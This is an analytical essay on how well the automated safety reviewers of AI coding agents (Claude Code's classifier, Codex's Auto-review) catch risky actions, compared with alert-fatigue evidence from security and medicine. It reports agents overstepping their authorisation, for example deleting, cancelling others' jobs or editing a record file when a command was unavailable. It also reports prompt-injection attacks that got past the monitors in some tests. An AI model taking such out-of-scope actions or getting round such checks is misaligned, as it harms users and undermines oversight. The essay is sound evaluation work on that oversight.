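According to OpenAI, Codex sends some requests to Auto-review rather than to the user, such as a command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network request or an edit outside the permitted folders. The reviewer is a second Codex agent. It receives a condensed record of the session with the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and relevant commands and their output. It can also look up more information without changing anything, but it rarely does.

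The reviewer weighs how clearly the user authorised the action against how much damage it could do, then returns a decision with a reason. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

Codex's reviewer sees command output, so it can check who owns job "abc123", but it may also read text written by an attacker. It never sees what happens inside the sandbox, so if a user gives the sandbox access to valuable files, the reviewer won't check changes made to them there.

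### What the companies' own tests found

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions in March. The 0.4% false-block rate comes from 10,000 real actions in its employees' sessions, and the 17% miss rate from the 52 real cases of overreach. The classifier missed 5.7% of the third set, which was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. Leaks are probably easier to judge because sending passwords to an unknown address is suspicious whatever the user asked for, while a deletion may be what the user wanted.

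The 17% miss rate is based on nine misses out of 52, so the true rate for cases like these could be roughly 9% to 30% (95% confidence interval).

Those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise. The set also can't show whether people or the classifier catch more, since some actions are in it only because a person refused them.

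Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that Codex's Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach, a miss rate of 9.7%. It caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks, in which planted text tries to redirect the agent, when they involved running remote code, exposing secrets or uploading data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the catch rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed actions because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed, so some of the labels may be wrong. They don't give the number of cases, so readers can't work out how uncertain these rates are.

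On real traffic, Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved by hand. The other 0.9% may not all be false blocks, because those requests were counted as acceptable only because someone clicked "approve". If some staff were approving by habit, some of the refusals may have been correct.

The 0.9% is also a share of requests to leave the sandbox, not of everything the agent did. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 actions include the file reads and edits that skip its classifier. If they do, the false-block rate among the commands the classifier checks is higher than 0.4%.

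Red-teamers, who deliberately try to get harmful actions past a classifier, have found misses in both products. After one red-teaming exercise, Anthropic cut its classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

### The prompt-injection comparison

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July 2026. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

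This is weak evidence about the classifiers, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the checks off. The agents themselves ignored nearly all the planted instructions, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with Full Access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, so Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI's safeguards made a much larger difference than Anthropic's classifier, although more risk remained.

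There are other reasons for caution. Zero successes in 72 distinct scenarios is compatible with up to about 4% of such scenarios working. The testers used a shared browser connection without the safeguards each company builds into its own. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

### Ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench to test requests that leave the target unclear, which none of the tests above concentrates on. It has 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some requests name one target and others a range of tickets, and the wording runs from a direct order to a remark that something "could use attention". Each simulated system contains items that the user is allowed to change and similar items that they are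 not. Claude Code's agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

| | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Acceptable actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands the classifier judged | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits it never saw | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Nearly all the unauthorised edits came from the task of deleting stored files. The simulation kept its record of these in a text file inside the project, and when the agent couldn't find the usual storage command, it edited the record instead. Editing a local list would rarely delete anything from real cloud storage, so the simulation probably exaggerates this gap. But Ji and colleagues point out that the gap is real for projects whose files control running systems or hold important data.

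Excluding the edits lowers the miss rate only from 81% to 70%. More worryingly, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised commands it judged and 32% of the acceptable ones. That gives a *d′* of about zero, the same as refusing at random, whereas Anthropic's own March figures give 3.6.

When the request concerned a production system or another high-impact target, the classifier became stricter but no better at telling unauthorised actions from acceptable ones. It blocked 25% of unauthorised actions instead of 12%, but also 35% of acceptable actions instead of 9%.

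The branch tasks closely resemble the request to "clean up old branches" that Anthropic gives as an example of what its classifier should stop. The classifier let through 17 of 22 unauthorised actions in those tasks. The sample is small, but it suggests that users shouldn't rely on the classifier to stop an agent from going too far when a request is vague.

The classifier helped little in this test, even compared with no check. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely with the checks off and 42 with the classifier on, a difference that could easily be chance. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be hard and ordinary work contains fewer like them.

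### Rules that nobody wrote down

Whether all 115 of those approvals were mistakes depends on the benchmark's answer key, which authorises only targets that match the right ticket, owner and environment. Ji and colleagues regard this as an objective standard. A model applied the key to each action, and a person who checked 50 of the model's labels agreed with 44.

That agreement shows that the labels follow the key fairly consistently, but not that the key interprets the requests correctly. For example, some requests ask the agent to cancel "my" stale jobs in a range of tickets, and others "the" stale jobs in the same range. For both, the key authorises cancelling only the user's own jobs, though a colleague who received the second request might reasonably cancel everyone's.

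Yang and colleagues ran the 128 tasks through Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code. They recorded 143 out-of-scope actions, meaning actions on targets the answer key doesn't authorise. The checkers approved 54% of these in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. As in the earlier study, none of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

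The researchers then looked for the rule that each approved action had broken. In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of any earlier command, so nobody had told the checkers about it.

Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request. One rule, for example, allowed deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and the component auth. Each product's checker then judged the same recorded actions again, with and without the rule.

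| Product | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, rule unstated | Missed, rule stated | False blocks, rule unstated | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false blocks both fell, so the checkers had become better at telling out-of-scope actions from in-scope ones, not just stricter. With the rule stated, Claude Code's *d′* is about 3.5, almost the same as in Anthropic's own test, though this estimate is based on only 24 out-of-scope actions.

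The table can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with an out-of-scope change, compared with 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's. Those differences reflect the agents' caution as well as the checkers' judgement.

Stronger models didn't make up for the missing rules. With a stronger checker, Codex missed 82 of the 84 actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. More information about the targets didn't help on average either. Across nine models, the miss rate was 58% with the basic record and 59% when the models could also see command outputs and each target's current owner and status. For example, knowing that a job belongs to Sam doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know that Sam's jobs are off limits.

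Once the rule was explicit, seeing earlier outputs became useful to the models and cut misses from 9% to 1%. The outputs helped most when an agent cancelled a job by its number, because the command doesn't show who owns the job. With the rule stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. Claude Code's classifier doesn't see those outputs, which helps protect it against planted instructions but makes some stated rules hard to enforce.

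Some of Codex's remaining misses have a different cause. In one run with the rules stated, its reviewer identified 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the effects were limited or reversible. OpenAI built Auto-review to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, so these approvals may be intended. An action that exceeds what the user authorised but could do little damage isn't dangerous in the sense used here, so some of the 16 may not be misses.

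Stating the rules also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the rules in the requests, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This probably matters more in practice than the checkers' improvement, since checkers can't miss actions that the agents never propose.

However, Yang and colleagues took the added rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. Real users will forget some, and the experiment didn't test partial or mistaken rules. Claude Code users can write their rules in `CLAUDE.md`, which guides both the agent and the classifier. Anthropic warns that a rule mentioned only in conversation can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session. For a firm guarantee, the company recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching actions before the classifier sees them.

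### Whose rules decide what counts as a miss?

A careful owner may know her team's unwritten rule that nobody touches Sam's jobs. If she sees a prompt to approve cancelling one, she can refuse. A hired reviewer can't know the rule, and neither can a classifier that sees only her request.

How the reviewers compare depends on the *ground truth*, the labels that a test treats as correct. Labels based on everything the owner wants give her an advantage that no amount of skill can match, but that advantage disappears if the labels are based only on what someone wrote down. For a team deciding whether to stop reviewing its own agents, the owner's full wishes are the better standard, because she bears the harm whether or not she stated the rule. The written rules are a fairer standard for judging how well a classifier uses the information it has.

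Still, a missing rule doesn't fully excuse an approval. If a request doesn't say whose files to delete and the deletion is permanent, a cautious reviewer can refuse without knowing the rule. Anthropic's policy requires this, because anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But the acceptable deletions in AmPermBench often came from equally vague requests, so a classifier that followed the policy strictly would have blocked many of those too. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule and can only allow or block can't reduce wrong approvals without increasing wrong blocks, or the reverse. Asking the user would settle the matter but would interrupt them.

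A single catch rate also hides how many of the dangerous actions broke unstated rules. Suppose a classifier misses 67% of those and 8% of the rest, as Claude Code's did with and without the rule. If a share *s* of dangerous actions break unstated rules, the overall miss rate is

0.67*s* + 0.08(1 − *s*).

If 92% of dangerous actions broke unstated rules, as in Yang and colleagues' set, the classifier would miss about 62% of them all. If 15% did, it would miss 17%, the same as Anthropic's March figure. The same classifier could therefore produce both results on different work. This is only a possible explanation, because Anthropic hasn't said how many of its 52 cases broke unstated rules. The 89% catch rate from its August experiment came from clearly dangerous commands, few of which can have depended on a rule that only the owner knew.

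The share of dangerous actions that break unstated rules matters less when the classifier is compared with habitual approval, because people who don't read the prompt can't apply what they know. In the running example, a habitual approver lets through 17 of 20 dangerous actions. This classifier would let through about 12, even if 92% of the dangerous actions broke unstated rules. A careful owner would let through one, so for her the choice of labels could turn a modest loss into a very large one.

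The miss rate can also change when the same test is repeated. Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 out-of-scope actions through Claude Code's checker three times under the original requests, with the same labels each time. The checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its miss rate ranged from 42% to 67%.

Owners have no such advantage when the harm is hidden in a file that the command runs, as can happen with `python3 setup.py`. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu and colleagues tested six existing systems on tasks with harm hidden this way. Between 35% and 94% of those tasks ended in damage, depending on the system.

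Wu and colleagues' own system runs each command in an isolated container, shows a reviewing model what changed, and then keeps or undoes the result. 7.8% of the tasks still ended in harm, and the system wrongly blocked only one of 102 harmless counterparts. It can undo changes inside the container but not a message that has already been sent, so it has to keep the network off while it tries the command.

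## What does computer security know about ignored warnings?

Nearly all the research on permission prompts for AI agents dates from 2026, but people have been answering other security warnings for decades. Some sort alerts for a living, and others are ordinary users whose browser or phone interrupts them.

Many large organisations have a *security operations centre*, a team that watches their computers and networks for attacks. Detection software compares activity with a set of rules and raises an *alert* when a rule matches. One common rule matches when a user logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. In a step called *triage*, a first-line analyst looks up related records and either closes the alert as harmless or passes it on for investigation. Often nobody looks at a closed alert again, so closing one about a real attack is the analyst's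 equivalent of approving a dangerous action.

In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount that Target's new detection tool had flagged the malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say security teams commonly do this because frequent false alarms make them afraid that an automatic response will disrupt the business.

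### How many alerts are false?

The 99% in that paper's title is one analyst's estimate. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, and the few who gave numbers differed widely. One survey respondent said one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200 were.

The interviewees also distinguished errors by the software from *benign triggers*, where the rule matches correctly but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. Most of the 99% were benign triggers. Permission prompts have the same problem, since the user wanted most deletions.

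In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois instead of asking people about them. Their table covers December 2020 to July 2022.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
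| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Successful attacks were even rarer than 0.01% suggests, because a single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, which would be nearly all of the 1,114 alerts. The first alert came at 03:44, and an analyst recognised the attack at 07:11.

Software automatically blocked the source of about 45% of the alerts. That left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked every day and spent 20 seconds on each alert, each person would need about eight and a half hours a day. The team presumably relies on grouping and ranking, and never opens most alerts individually.

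Even perfect triage would have missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, because they could not be detected from the network alerts. Broad allow-rules create a similar gap for coding agents.

### What the polls leave out

Companies that sell security software often publish much more dramatic figures. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* reports that organisations receive an average of 2,992 alerts a day and leave 63% of them unaddressed. In *Anton’s Alert Fatigue*, Chuvakin, who works at Google, collected similar claims, including one that teams ignore 62% of 3,832 daily alerts and another that 55% of teams miss critical alerts, often daily or weekly. He found much of this data conflicting and useless.

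Even if the vendors had no interest in the answer, a poll couldn't show whether the ignored alerts mattered. A team may miss very few alerts about attacks if it skips the 63% its software ranks lowest. If it skips 63% at random, it will miss about 63% of the alerts about attacks, though it may still notice an attack that sets off hundreds of alerts. Respondents also can't report attacks they never discovered.

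### How accurate are trained analysts?

Few researchers have tested analysts on real alerts. In a literature search for *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found 55 relevant user studies. Most were interviews, and only seven included a field exercise.

They then ran one themselves. Twelve full-time analysts at a European centre each judged six cases from the centre's past alerts, using their normal tools. Two of the cases were real threats. The analysts had 30 minutes for all six and knew that researchers were testing them.

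They got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%). They caught 19 of the 24 real threats (79%) and mistook five of the 48 harmless cases for threats. This gives a *d′* of about 2.1, only slightly above the 1.8 to 2.0 of the people without software backgrounds in Yan's experiment. The result suggests that a careful professional won't necessarily reach the 95% assumed for careful review in the earlier examples. It doesn't mean that training is worthless, because the cases were probably harder than Yan's.

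Analysts could correctly explain what had caused the alert in only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. One analyst finished in 18 minutes and was highly confident, but hadn't looked at the detailed fields and was among the three least accurate. Others complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the centre's database. So making more information available to reviewers doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

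The study is small, and the correct answer for one case is uncertain, because Moosmann and colleagues count it as a false alarm but describe it in a footnote as a true one. The analysts also knew they were being tested, and a third of the cases were real threats, so they may well catch a smaller share of threats in their daily work.

### Do false alarms make people miss real ones?

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a test of this with 51 people recruited at a university, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists. Each person judged 50 alarms about logins from distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

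The second group took about 21 seconds per alarm, compared with 16 in the first. For the median analyst in the second group, 33% of escalated alarms were real, compared with 80% in the first. The experimenters suggest that analysts would be considerably more accurate with fewer false alarms. But both groups judged about three quarters of all alarms correctly. The second group had far fewer real alarms to find and far more false ones to escalate by mistake. If its members had judged each type of alarm exactly as the first group did, only 30% to 40% of their escalations would have been real.

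The effect on missed attacks is less clear. The average catch rate was 78% in the first group and 69% in the second, but the second group had the higher median, and the difference could be chance. Each person in the second group saw only seven real alarms. The experimenters cite earlier work by Sawyer and Hancock on malicious emails, where detection suffered only once 99% of the messages were harmless, which fits the low-prevalence effect.

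This experiment lasted under an hour, and 14% of its alarms were real even in the harder condition, so it can't show what happens to someone who sees one dangerous action in hundreds of prompts. It does show that people can keep looking after a few dozen false alarms, at least when looking is their only task.

### Analysts against automated triage

A fair comparison would have analysts and software judge the same alerts and score both against labels that depend on neither. Anthropic's test with 1,053 people had this design. The studies of automated triage cited here each lack at least one part of it.

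*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system built for the security company Sophos that predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation into an alert. It relies largely on what analysts recently did with similar alerts. In six months of live use, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them automatically, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

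The system is scored against the analysts' own past decisions. If analysts habitually close some type of alert without reading it, the system will learn to close it too, and that will count as a success. The score therefore measures how well the system imitates analysts and can't show that it is better than they are. OpenAI's test of Auto-review on requests that its staff had approved has the same weakness. Imitating careful analysts would be valuable, but an action classifier trained on users' clicks would mostly learn to approve.

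*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) used labels that don't depend on analysts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, in which the attacks were known, and had AI agents investigate 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Five common ways of organising such an agent missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The researchers' own system, AIDA, missed 3.1%. In AIDA, one model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence.

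No human analysts took part, so the study can't show whether AIDA would beat them. The attacks may also have been easy to separate from normal activity. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Anyone who knew this in advance could have caught 98% of the attack alerts, slightly more than AIDA, by escalating every alert from those two rules.

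The simpler agents often failed by taking an empty search result as evidence of safety, although it showed only that one search had found nothing. Letting an agent review its own verdicts made the results worse. With one method, the agent corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong. With another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. This is some support for having a separate model check an agent's actions, as Claude Code and Codex do, instead of asking the agent whether it is sure.

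### Browser warnings

Browser warnings reach ordinary users, who have no training in triage and are trying to do something else. In that respect, they are more like permission prompts than a security centre's alerts are.

In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed real users in May and June of that year. The browsers recorded whether people continued to the page anyway.

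| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site contains malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site is a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Site's security certificate is invalid | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People evidently don't click through every security message they see. They heeded between 77% and 93% of the malware and phishing warnings, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

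One likely reason is that malware and phishing warnings are rare and usually right, while an invalid certificate often means only that a harmless site is badly configured, and many users have learned this. Like the approval rate for permission prompts, the 70.2% therefore includes many correct decisions to continue, so it isn't a miss rate.

Design seems to matter too. The certificate warning had the same meaning in both browsers, but people continued past it twice as often in Chrome. Firefox required more clicks to continue. It also remembered the user's decision by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on later visits, so one person who regularly used a badly configured site could add many click-throughs to Chrome's total. The two browsers may also have had different kinds of users.

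Experiments inside Chrome avoid that last problem. In 2014 Felt and colleagues showed some Chrome users a warning styled like Firefox's, which closed part of the gap between the browsers. A redesign they reported in 2015 made the safe choice prominent and hid the option to continue behind another click. The share of people who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, but most still didn't understand what the warning meant.

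That redesign works by steering people who don't understand the question towards turning back, which is nearly always safe in a browser. For a coding agent, steering everyone towards "deny" would only set a stricter threshold, because it would also block the routine commands that make up most prompts.

### Android permissions

In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied a warning more similar to the permission prompt. Before installing an app, Android at the time showed a list of the permissions the app would get, such as access to the user's contacts or location, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory.

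Only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during an installation, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. A minority noticed the permission lists and understood them reasonably well, and some people said they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

Like a coding agent's prompts, these lists appeared because of what the software requested, whether or not anything was wrong, and nearly every app produced one. The 17% measures attention, so its closeness to the testers' 13.6% is partly a coincidence. But in both studies, most people gave little thought to a routine request that stood between them and something they wanted.

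### Does changing a warning's appearance help?

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. It's part of alert fatigue, but it can happen even when every warning is important. In a 2015 study, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues measured it directly by showing people pictures of security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed in appearance, such as in colour or layout, held people's attention better.

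A weaker brain response doesn't prove that someone will make a worse decision, because people also need less effort to recognise a familiar picture. In 2018 Vance and colleagues therefore reported two longer experiments. In the first, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In the second, people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones over three weeks. They heeded the warnings less and less when the design stayed the same. When the design changed, adherence fell more slowly and was still higher at the end.

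That is the best evidence here that habituation changes decisions as well as attention. The study followed the same people over time and controlled which design each person saw, so its results don't depend on who stayed longest. The early-to-late comparison among Anthropic's testers does have that weakness.

The benefit seems unlikely to last for users of coding agents. Someone installing apps sees a few warnings a day, while a developer may answer more prompts in one afternoon than those participants did in three weeks. New designs can make people look again, but after hundreds of harmless prompts in a row, people will probably learn to ignore those designs too.

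### How far does this carry over to permission prompts?

Security alerts aren't always more likely than permission prompts to involve real danger, even though an alert appears because a detector has matched something suspicious, while a prompt usually appears because of the type of action. Danger was probably more common among alerts at Sophos, where analysts opened investigations into 13.5% of 1.2 million alerts, than among the requests OpenAI's classifier reviewed, of which it denied about 1%. But in Illinois, only 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks. The comparison therefore depends on the security centre and on whether failed attacks count as danger.

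A clearer difference is the number of chances to notice a problem. The Illinois break-in set off 1,101 alerts, and an analyst needed to recognise only one. If an analyst had an independent 15% chance of recognising each alert, they would have a 96% chance of noticing the attack after 20 alerts. Real chances aren't independent, but a security centre can neglect most of its alerts and still catch many attacks. A user, however, often gets only one prompt for a destructive command, which runs as soon as they approve it.

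Fatigue also has different effects in the two settings. An overloaded analyst can leave an alert in the queue, which is why security surveys include questions about unexamined alerts. A coding agent usually waits for an answer to its prompt, so a tired user who wants the work to continue has to click "approve". That click is recorded as consent, while a neglected alert leaves no such record. The incentives differ too, since analysts at outsourced security centres told Alahmadi and colleagues that they report too much rather than too little, partly for fear of fines, whereas a user who refuses a prompt mainly delays their own work.

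Analysts can spend minutes on a case and search other records, but they often don't know the business they protect. One interviewee described puzzling over a surge of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new tool nobody had told the team about. An action classifier has the same problem with an owner's unstated rules.

The browser studies suggest making use of what the owner knows by asking her only when there is a specific reason for concern, as browsers do with malware warnings. However, Yan's participants were no stricter when they saw only the actions a model was uncertain about. The model's uncertainty was a much weaker signal than a browser's list of known malware sites. For people to respond to a classifier as they do to malware warnings, it would probably have to be right nearly every time it interrupts and explain what it has found.

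## What does medicine know about ignored alerts?

Hospitals keep detailed patient records, so researchers can judge afterwards whether a doctor was right to ignore an alert. Much of this research concerns alarms on bedside monitors and alerts that appear when a doctor orders a medicine.

In many hospitals, doctors order medicines through software that checks each order against the patient's allergies, age, kidney function and other medicines. When a rule matches, an alert interrupts the doctor, who can change the order or confirm it anyway. Researchers call confirming it an *override*. An override resembles approving a permission prompt, because in both cases the action then goes ahead.

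In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), van der Sijs recalls that when she led a Rotterdam hospital's electronic ordering project, doctors complained to her about useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them. Her 2006 literature review with three colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, covered 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. At one hospital, they overrode 90% of all alerts but only 27% of those about serious overdoses.

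Override rates have stayed high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. That is close to the rate at which users approve coding agents' prompts.

### When is an override a mistake?

Overriding an alert is sometimes the right decision. Researchers examined overrides in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and 99 of them concerned a recorded allergy to paracetamol. In 89 of these cases, the record listed a reaction to a product that combined paracetamol with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, so paracetamol may not have been the cause. The software also warned about patients receiving two blood thinners when the doctor was switching them from one to the other.

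To separate such cases from mistakes, two pharmacists judged 2,448 of the unit doctors' overrides against criteria written in advance for each type of alert. They considered 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who didn't know these verdicts, found possible or definite harm from the medicine after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The pharmacists' labels therefore seem to reflect real differences in risk, although in 52 of the 56 cases of harm the patient's illness could also have been the cause.

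A study of three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital found that doctors overrode 73.3% of them and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. The proportion varied widely with the type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Patient already takes the same or a similar drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Hospital prefers another drug | 82.5% |
| Another drug would suit the patient's age better | 26.4% |
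| Another drug would suit the patient's kidneys better | 2.2% |

These figures also give a rough miss rate. Out of 1,000 alerts, doctors overrode 733 and heeded 267. About 293 of the overrides (40%) were wrong. If doctors were right to heed all 267, they should have heeded 560 alerts in total and missed 52% of them. If some of the heeded alerts were false alarms, the miss rate was higher. So doctors could override 73% of alerts and still act on nearly half of those that mattered.

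The share of overrides that are appropriate can also mislead when overrides are rare. In the Boston units, doctors overrode 2.3% of alerts about medicines unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers judged 86% of the overrides they examined inappropriate. That implies about 20 inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts, while doctors heeded 977. Doctors in the same units overrode 97% of dose and kidney alerts but still heeded most alerts about older patients, so any fatigue they felt had not made them ignore every kind of alert.

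One hospital's result for a type of alert also doesn't necessarily apply elsewhere. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that 29.4% of 289 overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate, compared with 2.2% at the teaching hospital. In the Boston units, about half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned salts such as potassium, and the researchers considered those alerts clinically insignificant. Whether doctors are right to ignore kidney alerts depends on which rules the hospital has switched on.

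Inappropriate overrides don't always harm patients. Three studies in the 2006 review found harm after 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of them also reported how often heeding the alert could have prevented the harm, which was 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

### Why do doctors stop responding?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. In *cognitive overload*, clinicians have too much information to sort through and can't pick out the useful alerts. *Desensitisation* is another name for habituation. If overload is the cause, hospitals should send fewer useless alerts, whereas desensitisation is a reason to change how alerts look.

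One study analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders, such as that a patient was due for a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug alerts. With each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. When the share of repeats (the same reminder about the same patient within a year) rose by five percentage points, acceptance fell by 10%. The number of a clinician's patients or visits made no difference, so the number of reminders per visit and the share that were repeats seem to have mattered, rather than how busy the clinician was overall.

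To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, the flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

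The result for repeats doesn't prove that clinicians had stopped paying attention, either. If a clinician had a good reason to reject a reminder in March, the same reason may well hold in June. For drug alerts, a clinician who overrode the first alert overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient. Nearly a third of drug alerts were repeats, so many interruptions produced almost no new decisions. But hiding a repeat also removes a small chance to correct a mistake.

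Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) also described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Some felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. So people who say they aren't tired of alerts may still be ignoring them.

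### Alarms at the bedside

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure, and raises an alarm when a reading leaves its set range or the heart's rhythm looks abnormal. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days and counted 2,558,760 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

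Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can produce a signal that looks like a dangerous rhythm. But one patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the recordings, accounted for 45% of the alarms, so the overall false-alarm rate may not be typical. The rate also varied by problem, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat.

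Even correct alarms seldom required treatment. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 episodes lasted the 30 seconds after which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and only one of the six patients who had them survived to leave hospital.

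Poor settings caused some of the alarms. One patient's heart beat 130 to 135 times a minute, just above the default limit of 130, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit. Sandbox settings affect the number of permission prompts in much the same way.

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) found that the more non-actionable alarms a patient had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond. The researchers filmed 36 nurses looking after 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and needed a response, even if the staff failed to give one. By this standard, 87.1% of alarms in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward were non-actionable. They measured response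 time as how long a nurse took to check on a patient when an alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room.

Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could a sensible inference. A loose sensor that has caused 80 false alarms will probably cause another, and a nurse with several patients has reason to check on another patient first. The study was also too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each patient was. Four of the nurses said they responded faster because they knew someone was filming them.

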